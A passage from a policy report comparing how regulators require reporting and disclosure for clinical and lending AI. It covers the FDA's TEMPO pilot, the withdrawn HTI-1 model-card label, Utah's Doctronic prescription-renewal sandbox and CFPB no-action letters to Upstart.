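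The same uncertainty affects consent. Federal rules on clinical investigations normally require a firm that tests an unauthorised device on people to get their informed consent and a review by an independent ethics board. The FDA lists both sets of rules among those it might not enforce for a pilot participant. *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (FDA, 2026) gives premarket authorisation and investigational device requirements as examples of what the agency will not enforce, so a reader cannot tell whether it has relaxed the consent rules for anyone. If it has, a patient might use a device without the firm telling them that the FDA has not evaluated whether it works.

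### Who has joined, and what they have published

FDA (2026) announced the first participant in its digital device pilot, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on 22 July. Dexcom's program gives patients and clinicians data and AI insights, and is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Cadence, SonderMind and Limbic had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Cadence's tool, HypertensionOS, helps doctors and advanced practice nurses adjust blood pressure medication. SonderMind is developing a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's product uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

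Limbic's product does not clearly meet the requirement that a device carry no potential for serious risk. People with significant depression can be at risk of suicide, and a voice agent that responds badly could seriously harm them. The FDA may have good reasons to think that the clinician's supervision addresses this risk, but it does not explain them in its public list. While the FDA was choosing participants, patient groups called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, as MedTech Dive reported. In August, FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

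The public list gives each participant's device, clinical area, intended use and contraindications, and a statement that the FDA has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses. It contains no results, but it is too early to expect many. If Dexcom reports every six months from the day of its selection, its first report is due in late January 2027. Cadence plans to report data on safety, performance and patient outcomes, according to MedTech Dive, but its interim reports would go to the FDA, and the published terms include no promise to release them.

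According to the FDA's training slides on the pilot, Medicare's ACCESS model will include a public directory of outcomes, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Since ACCESS pays for care as a whole, these figures will probably reflect everything a clinic does for its patients, so it may be hard to isolate the effect of one device.

### One dosing tool, two routes

A hypothetical start-up has an AI program that recommends a dose of a blood pressure drug. The program takes the patient's age, weight, kidney test results and blood pressure readings from clinic visits, and gives the doctor one number.

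Suppose first that the start-up assesses itself. Its program takes separate measurements as inputs, the user is a doctor and nothing is urgent. The program counts as a device because it gives a single answer, so the start-up needs the FDA's enforcement discretion, which applies only if just one option is clinically appropriate. That is debatable, since one doctor might start with a low dose and another with a medium one. The start-up decides that the guidelines support a single dose for each patient, writes an explanation for doctors and begins selling without sending the FDA anything.

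On the other route, the start-up applies to TEMPO and the FDA selects it. The start-up registers, lists the device, hands over its safety data and agrees to report every six months.

Suppose the program recommends too high a dose for people with poor kidney function because the start-up had little data on them. It advises on 50,000 patients a year across 200 clinics. About 2,000 of them have poor kidney function, and the error causes 100 of those to faint and injure themselves. The average clinic sees one such injury every two years. Its doctors will probably not suspect the software, because older people on blood pressure drugs faint for many reasons.

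If the start-up assessed itself, it might receive a few complaints, which it would have no duty to count or pass on. The best protection would be the explanation it wrote for doctors. If that mentioned the lack of data on kidney patients, a careful doctor might choose a lower dose and prevent the injury, which a report to a regulator could not do for that patient. Under TEMPO, a six-month report could cover about 1,000 patients with poor kidney function and 50 injuries among them, a rate of 5%. That rate should stand out if the firm's data plan separates patients by kidney function and someone at the FDA reads the report.

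| Who | Self-assessment | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA | Nothing, unless someone complains | That the program exists, its safety data, interim reports and later a marketing submission |
| The doctor | The basis of each recommendation, in whatever form the start-up chooses | Device labelling, unless the FDA agrees to relax it |
| The clinic that buys the program | What the start-up tells it | The same, plus the FDA's entry and perhaps Medicare's outcome figures |
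| The patient | Nothing that the FDA requires | Possibly a consent form; otherwise only what is on the FDA's website |
| Researchers and the public | Nothing that the FDA requires | The maker, the device, its intended use and a warning that the FDA has not evaluated its effectiveness; perhaps Medicare's outcome figures |

Doctors may learn less under TEMPO because the pilot's published terms do not include the explanation that the FDA recommends for decision support software. The two sets of duties would work better together, since the explanation would help doctors avoid errors and the reports would reveal the ones they miss.

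A firm that qualifies for both routes currently has little reason to choose TEMPO unless it wants help gathering evidence for a marketing submission. TEMPO is more attractive to firms that cannot assess themselves. If the start-up improved its program by adding a continuous stream of readings from a home monitor, the program would fail the first statutory criterion. It would then need ordinary authorisation or a place in the pilot, which requires reports. The existing version, which uses less information about the patient, could stay on sale without reporting anything.

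## What did the US label for clinical AI require, and why was it withdrawn?

One federal disclosure duty covered clinical AI whether or not the FDA reviewed it. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is in the same department as the FDA and certifies the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient records. In December 2023, ONC issued a rule called HTI-1, which required certified software to show its users 31 facts about each predictive tool that came with it. The duty began in January 2025, and a second rule, HTI-5, ends it on 28 December 2026.

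### What the label contained

HTI-1 applied to tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse, whether or not the tools counted as medical devices. Typical examples are alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis and scores for the risk that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital.

ONC called the 31 facts source attributes, and many people call the whole set an AI model card. They fall into nine groups:

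| Group | Items | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded the work, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool should inform a clinician's decision or replace it |
| Cautions | 2 | Patients and situations the tool does not suit, and its known risks and limits |
| Training data | 4 | Which patients the data included or left out, how well they represent the tool's future patients, and whether the tool uses facts such as race, sex or age |
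| Fairness | 2 | Steps the developer took to keep the output fair and reduce bias |
| Outside testing | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, how, and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks accuracy and fairness over time, and the results on local data |
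| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

For about a third of these items, including all those on outside testing, the software could state that the information was not available. That weakened the label where buyers most needed it, although it still helps buyers to know before a purchase that information on outside testing is missing. The rule was also weaker for tools that hospitals obtained from other companies. According to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, ONC dropped a proposal that the software clearly indicate when attributes from other parties were unavailable.

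In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. As the California Department of Justice (2026) recounts, the tool used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and so cost less, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. A label would have had to describe both the output, a prediction of cost, and the intended use, finding the patients with the greatest needs. An attentive committee might have noticed the mismatch. But the fairness figures could have reassured it, because a developer that compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found no bias.

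HTI-1 also required developers to manage risk. They had to analyse each predictive tool for problems with its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, reduce the risks they found, and set policies for handling the tool's data. They also had to publish a summary of this work, which was open to anyone, while the source attributes were for users of the software. Neither duty required developers to report harm to patients, so the label could help a hospital choose a tool but could not give ONC a count of any later harms.

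### How a voluntary programme reached nearly every hospital

The law does not require software companies to seek ONC's certification, but those that want to sell record software to American hospitals have little choice. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programme, which promotes the exchange of patient records, and Medicare pays less to hospitals that do not take part. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

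This approach let ONC cover a lot of clinical AI without deciding which tools were medical devices or how risky each one was. But the duty was tied to the record software, so a company that sold the same kind of sepsis alert directly to a hospital, outside any certified product, did not have to provide a label.

### The withdrawal

HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on 29 December 2025, set out ONC's proposal to drop the label. ONC took comments until 27 February 2026. It planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one on decision support, which would lose both the source attributes and the risk management duty.

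ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had retreated a long way on the rest of its proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 (Landi, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, 2026). But it still removed the label, although a large majority of those who commented on the label wanted to keep it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The rule, including the label's removal, takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

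Besides the president's orders on deregulation, ONC gave three main reasons: clinicians made little use of the label, the burden of complying with it discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

### Did anyone read it?

ONC wrote in its proposal that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed one. It also found no published research showing that the label had helped health care organisations evaluate AI or use it well.

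The claim about clinicians is plausible, because people rarely read other disclosures. The missing evidence means less than it might seem to, because the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and HTI-1 had not required anyone to count how often users opened the attributes. An administrator who read a printed copy before a purchase would also have left no trace in the software. Still, ONC had justified HTI-1 partly by the savings and benefits it expected, so it is fair to ask for some sign of them.

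Critics of the withdrawal mostly replied that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic recounts that some commenters argued the label was for the teams that buy, govern and check a hospital's software. The Minnesota Department of Health called the model card a "nutrition label" that helps providers vet AI products. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance for academic medical centres, lists the attributes among the documents a centre should demand before it accepts a clinical AI tool. The guide also credits the rule with leading several large centres to adopt the model card format.

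The most detailed evidence came from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office began asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and reported that vendors often withheld important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced or increased bias.

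These answers show a need for something like the label, but not that the label met it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the duty did. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. That is weak evidence of demand, since people can value transparency and never open a model card. The coalition's introduction of its own model cards at 36 health systems is better evidence, but it also slightly supports ONC's case, because those hospitals got cards without relying on the federal rule.

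WEDI, an industry group that works on health data exchange, told ONC it had heard from physicians who found the decision support criterion valuable. This account is secondhand, and the criterion covered more than the label.

The most useful evidence would have been a record of hospitals that rejected a tool, or limited its use, because of something in the attributes. Neither side could produce one, and Bonta's letter names no such hospital. On balance, the critics' account of the label's readers seems right, since a purchasing committee, unlike a nurse in the middle of a shift, has the time and authority to act on a page of test results. But how many hospital committees were using the label by 2026 is unknown.

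### Does another regulator cover the same ground?

ONC's argument about overlap is the weakest of the three, because the label was usually the only detailed federal disclosure for decision support software that the FDA does not review.

Some tools that affect patients are not medical products in any ordinary sense. Scheduling software is one example, and the FDA would have no reason to look at it. The University of California, San Francisco reported bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. The algorithm led clinics to double-book poorer and marginalised patients more often than others.

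The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to many of these tools, but it binds the hospital or clinic, not the developer. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. One of the label's 31 attributes covered almost exactly this information. Removing the label leaves providers with that duty but no longer requires developers to give them the information, and Bonta warned that compliance would become much more difficult.

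The nondiscrimination rule also has little to do with overall accuracy. A sepsis alert that misses half of the cases in every patient group may be a bad product without being discriminatory.

### What did it cost developers?

Healthcare IT News reports that developers had complained about the workload and tight deadlines since HTI-1. According to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), ONC postponed other certification requirements so that developers could concentrate on decision support during 2024, which suggests it expected the work to be heavy.

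The label's actual burden is hard to determine. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including 14 abolished criteria unrelated to the label. The main trade group for health record software, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of the changes on the day of the final rule but did not mention the label.

Developers had a better argument about fairness between companies, telling ONC it was "unacceptable" that other technology firms selling similar AI did not face the same requirements. A hospital could indeed run two similar tools, one with a full label and the other with none, because only certified developers had to provide one. Bonta answered that certification sets expectations for the entire industry, so removing the requirement would bring every firm down to the level of the least transparent. This may be true of large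 purchasers, who can ask an uncertified vendor for the same list, but it does not make the burden more even.

Bonta also suggested revising the model card if providers found it hard to use. A shorter card might have partly addressed the complaints about cost and unread information. It would not have made coverage more even, because ONC's certification rules apply only to companies that seek certification.

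### What remains after December 2026

Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes listed in HTI-1 into their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so and to require a fresh copy with every model update. A large health system will often get what it asks for, but a small rural hospital buying the same software has less bargaining power and may have nobody on staff who knows what to ask. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, health department leaders said that the sector wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

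A contract also has to replace the developer's monitoring duties, or the hospital has to do the monitoring itself. Records from a Medicare pilot called WISeR illustrate what monitoring can reveal. In the pilot, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, and part of their pay comes from the savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers thus approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had to sue to obtain the records. A label could have disclosed how Medicare pays the vendors, but only records of actual decisions could show how often reviewers overruled the AI.

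State law mostly controls what hospitals and insurers do with AI, not what developers must tell them. California's attorney general advised in 2025 that an insurer may break state law if it uses AI to deny claims in a way that overrides doctors' views on necessary treatment. A clinic may break it by double-booking patients because software predicts they will miss appointments. Other states are writing differing rules on chatbot disclosures, mental health, and software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, according to *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026).

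General consumer law still punishes false claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a health care AI developer over false claims it had made to providers about its products. Such cases are much harder to bring against a developer that publishes no performance figures, and from 28 December the federal certification programme will no longer require them.

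## What do regulatory sandboxes make AI companies report?

A firm in a regulatory sandbox must accept the regulator's terms before its relief begins. Officials therefore know which system they have exempted and can write reporting duties into the agreement. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes its signed agreements, which show such terms in practice. The best documented is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions.

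### What Doctronic agreed to

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI for 12 months. The promise is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The promise covers only renewals, and patients keep their right to sue.

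A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment or change a dose, and it may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances.

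Human review was to become lighter in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the check would come afterwards. From then on, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

| Duty | What Doctronic must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| User notice | Its name and contact details, the fact that the user is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state | Before the AI goes further with the request; the user must acknowledge it |
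| Periodic report | How many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed and how often the two agreed, complaints, trends its physicians noticed, and a random sample of cases without personal details | Monthly |
| Review results | Performance in each of the three phases | No date set |
| Incident report | Any complaint, and any adverse health outcome from a renewal that Doctronic becomes aware of | No deadline set |
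| Exit report | An account of how people used the system, with any harm, lawsuits and complaints | Within 30 days of the end |

These requirements are demanding for an exempted system. The monthly counts let the state calculate a rate for any complaints, and the random sample makes it harder for Doctronic to send only its best cases. The agreement also bars the company from mentioning in advertising that it participates, unless it has written approval, so it cannot easily present the exemption as a state endorsement.

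The duty to report incidents is weaker because it covers only those Doctronic finds out about. Suppose the AI renews a blood pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys are failing, and she collapses. She will probably go to a hospital, which has no duty to tell Doctronic. The AI would ask about side effects if she requested another renewal, but a patient who has been badly hurt is less likely to come back. The agreement doesn't require the company to contact patients after a renewal to ask how they are.

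The reporting terms also do not mention changes to the AI, although Doctronic's proposal describes using clinical outcomes to improve it. An agreement rate from March may not apply to the software that patients use in August. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello raised a related worry in *JAMA Health Forum* about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

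The user notice gives patients somewhere to complain other than the company. Its four required items do not include Utah's relaxation of a licensing rule. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic separately promises to notify patients of the programme and obtain their consent to take part.

### What happens if the company does not report

If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company cannot offer an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can pursue its normal remedies.

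This is more practical than the FDA's all-or-nothing choice over decision support software, because Utah can ask for a missing figure. But the agreement sets no fine for a late or incomplete report, so the only real penalty is losing the regulatory relief. Officials who hope to learn from a trial may hesitate to end it over paperwork, especially since the monthly reports would stop too. It is also unclear whether the company would still have to submit an exit report if the agreement became void.

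Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes an earlier Utah agreement, from December 2024, with the maker of a wellness app for teenagers. If the app breached the relaxed rule itself by straying into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company had 30 days to correct it.

### The first reports

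Doctronic's service opened in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports, roughly the number expected if monthly reporting began at launch. It described the reports as being in "substantial compliance" with the contract. The word "substantial" suggests that something was missing or different, but the office did not say what.

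The office and Doctronic had also agreed to narrow the data, putting core safety measures first and leaving economic and public health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, for later. That order makes sense because convenience matters little if a system is dangerous, but a trial that postpones its outcome measures can end before it collects them. The first 12 months began at signing, more than two months before the service opened, and in spring 2026 the office still had no robust evidence of benefit. It had anecdotes about multilingual support, round-the-clock availability and more thorough medical histories.

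Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had analysed cases in which the AI and the supervising clinician disagreed, and had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team, which deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. These findings address the concern about addictive drugs better than the concern that a patient could lie to get a blood thinner renewed.

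In May, the state released five months of results. TechTarget reports them as percentages, without the number of cases behind them. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed that this was right | 19 |
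| Passed the case to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The state has drawn attention to the caution, and the office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the initial results suggested the programme was working.

The six requests in the second row matter more for safety. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and in the other 9% they wanted to know something the AI had not established. In the first phase, a physician could ask before the drug left the pharmacy, but in the second phase the patient could already have the drug before a physician looked. Most of these renewals may have been harmless, as the company's risk ratings suggest, but at that rate the change of phase would affect 9% of the AI's recommendations to renew.

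The 91% is hard to interpret without the number of cases. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95% if the figure came from 100 recommendations, and from about 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000. Doctronic already has to send the state these counts every month, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

The measure has limits even with a large sample. Reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a fact the AI never asked about. The company's own physicians also take part in the review. Utah's undated slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. The slides also list third-party validation of the reported data as an improvement to the pilot.

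### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, recommended on 20 April 2026 that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires checking for side effects and new drug interactions and judging whether the treatment still works. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that members had essentially been told they had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

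The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. They offered to go through the pilot's data with the board, but complained that the 11 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open meetings law.

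The state was right that the first phase carried little more risk than an ordinary telehealth renewal. The state medical board's complaint about being left out was also fair. Doctronic's proposal had promised that the board would receive the results of the company's performance reviews, but nobody had told the board to expect them.

Other groups supported the board's case. ACP, a doctors' organisation, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals unless there was independently validated evidence and adverse event reporting. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that the state could not safely treat renewals as low-risk administrative work.

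In response to this pressure, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed several new conditions on 6 May. Doctronic should recommend that patients let it retrieve their health records or, failing that, have a free video visit with one of its clinicians. If a patient declined, the company should record why. The office rejected a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It conceded that a full record helps most with long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

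The office had also found that Doctronic's public terms of service denied liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. The agreement had preserved patients' legal remedies, but a patient who read only the company's website could have concluded that she had none.

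The memorandum's proposals on particular drugs came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who were worried about several medicines on the list, including blood thinners, steroids and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state later removed flecainide and the sedative butalbital. This is probably the clearest benefit of transparency in the pilot, and it came from publishing the list rather than from a report of harm. Outside experts objected before the state had heard of any serious injury.

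The office also changed the test for ending the first phase. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions across all drugs, but each group of medicines now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions made up mostly of common blood pressure drugs could have ended the phase for blood thinners too, even if the AI had hardly handled them. The published list sorts drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions under prior review.

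### Does the FDA need to approve it?

Utah's agreement does not bind the FDA, which could treat Doctronic's system as a medical device because it deals directly with patients, not clinicians. The system meets the FDA's definition of a device, according to an analysis in *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctronic and Utah regard prescribing as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to the analysis, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval suggests that the law is at least unsettled.

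The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves the company with less certainty than firms in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which receive the agency's agreement on particular requirements. If the system is a device, it also means that nobody is enforcing the federal duty to report injuries, so oversight of injury reporting depends entirely on Utah's agreement.

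Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah could find out because its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs and requires it to provide them if the office asks.

### Stricter terms for newer pilots

Utah's later agreements are more exact. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's signed agreement named the measures for each phase but set no minimum scores. Its published agreement rate of 91% would have fallen short of Legion's first threshold if both companies count agreement the same way.

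In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its AI issues first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients in which a physician approves each prescription. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews the results daily. The state's general description of such pilots differs somewhat, with two physicians approving each prescription at first and weekly reviews in the next stage.

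Utah's new health AI pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

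For pilots like Nolla's, the office describes these reporting terms:

- The company files safety summaries every month and operational reports every quarter, covering agreement rates, complaints and the cases in which a hard stop blocked the AI.
- It must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours.
- Such a report immediately pauses the AI's autonomous work, and physicians go back to checking every case.
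- Independent auditors and academic organisations examine decision logs and test the safeguards, so that the state does not rely only on the company's figures.

The automatic pause may be the most important of these. In the earlier break-even calculation, a duty to report was worth little when officials rarely acted on reports. The pause is a first protective step that takes effect even if no official has read the report. But a company knows that reporting a severe event will trigger the pause, which gives it a reason to classify a borderline event as less than severe. The design therefore needs auditors to have access to the logs.

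The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) also requires the office to audit participants regularly and to report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. The workload could become a problem. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals. If the office approved them all, monthly reports alone would come to about 480 a year.

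Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026. Without an extension, its exit report fell due in late November.

### Texas, Congress, the European Union and the UK

Other sandboxes differ most in how quickly they learn about a single incident and in who may read the final results.

| Scheme | Relief | Single incidents | Regular reports | Final report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
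| Utah, Doctronic | State licensing rules, for 12 months at first | No deadline | Monthly | Company, within 30 days | The agreement and summaries of results |
| Utah, pilots like Nolla's | State licensing rules, for 12 months at first | 24 hours for severe events | Monthly and quarterly | Depends on the agreement | The agreement |
| Texas | State laws, for up to 36 months | No deadline in the sandbox provisions | Quarterly | None specified | The state's annual report on the programme |
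| US SANDBOX Act, a bill | Federal rules, for up to ten years | 72 hours | Recurring | Not a central feature | Public notice |
| EU AI Act | No fines under the Act for firms that follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | Serious incidents in real-world tests, within the Act's deadlines | Depends on the agreed plan | The authority writes it | The exit report if both sides agree; annual reports by authorities |

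Texas's quarterly reporting schedule is slow for health care. A firm could hurt a patient in the first week of a quarter and not report it until three months later. The law covers any industry, which may explain why it sets no faster deadline. A state agency could still require faster reports as a condition of its approval.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than anything in the Doctronic agreement or the Texas statute. But few AI systems stay on the market for ten years, so a reporting system designed for an experiment would in effect be permanent for many products. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

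The EU's approach to exit reports is unusual. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the national authority writes the report, describing what the firm did in the sandbox, the results and the lessons. The firm can then use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it positively into account. This gives a firm with good results a reason to finish the trial and cooperate with the authority.

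Under the same article, the European Commission and the board of national regulators may read an exit report only with the firm's agreement, and the report may be published only if both the firm and the authority explicitly consent. A company whose system failed would have little reason to agree, so the next applicant could repeat the mistake. National authorities must also publish annual reports or summaries of them, which could include some lessons without naming the firm.

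The two British schemes mainly help companies comply with existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing supports financial firms that try out AI in real markets. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, which works with developers on problems that AI medical devices raise, such as how to detect errors once a product is in use. The agency has published a report on the pilot phase. Participants generally keep their ordinary reporting duties, so the schemes need fewer substitute ones. Both schemes are more like research projects than exemptions, and other developers can learn more from their published findings than they would from a confidential exit report.

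### Complaints about Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah had published some complaint data before it created its AI office. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services that let non-lawyers own law firms and let software and people without a law licence give some kinds of legal help. The court told its regulators to watch for three harms: clients getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buying a service they do not need.

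Participants regularly sent data on the services they provided, and riskier participants reported more often. The regulators published activity reports that gave both the number of complaints and the number of services, so readers could calculate a complaint rate, which they cannot do with the percentages from the Doctronic pilot. Complaints about harm were rare relative to the number of services, and the court extended the sandbox from two years to seven.

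Low complaint rates are weaker evidence that a harm is rare when the people harmed may not notice it. A client who lost her home after missing a court deadline has good reason to complain, but a client whose software overlooked a defence may never learn that she had one, and might leave a good review. Only someone who understands the law and reads the file would notice the error. Patients may also not notice when an AI renews a drug that no longer suits them, so Utah's physician reviews and random samples are likely to find problems that its complaint line will not.

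## What have no-action letters asked of AI in lending and finance?

A no-action letter can carry reporting duties much like those in Utah's sandbox agreements, because the regulator can set conditions before it promises anything. The clearest example is Upstart, a US company whose AI model helps lenders decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter to Upstart in September 2017 and gave the company another in November 2020. An independent monitor also examined the model and published its findings, so there are two accounts to compare.

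### What the Bureau promised

Upstart's model used data such as credit history and income, but also an applicant's education and work history. In its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017), the company argued that this helped people with short credit records, for whom traditional scores work poorly. It was worried about disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than others. A lender can defend such a practice if it serves a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory practice would meet. Upstart believed its model was lawful but did not know how much testing regulators would consider enough, and it wrote that this uncertainty had made it hard to raise money.

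In 2017 the Bureau's staff said only that they did not then intend to recommend action. In CFPB (2020), the Bureau itself committed for 36 months not to bring a case over alleged discrimination by the model. It also committed not to penalise Upstart afterwards for what the company had done under the letter, unless Upstart had broken the terms and substantially injured consumers by doing so. The Bureau warned that such a case was particularly likely if the injury had gone unnoticed because Upstart failed to report a problem. A company that hid a harm could therefore lose its protection for the past as well as the future, which is a better incentive to report than anything in the Doctronic agreement.

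### What Upstart had to report

For the 2017 letter, Upstart promised to keep testing its model for discrimination, share the results, and tell the Bureau before new variables became eligible for use. It reported every quarter. The 2020 letter added detail. Upstart had to:

- notify the Bureau of significant changes to the model before making them;
- supply technical documentation, and reports on how its customers and the model's performance were changing;
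- test the model for adverse effects on protected groups and for accuracy within each group;
- look for less discriminatory versions that would still meet its business needs;
- compare the model with other credit models to see whether it widened access to loans;
- give the Bureau the software code it used to carry out this plan.

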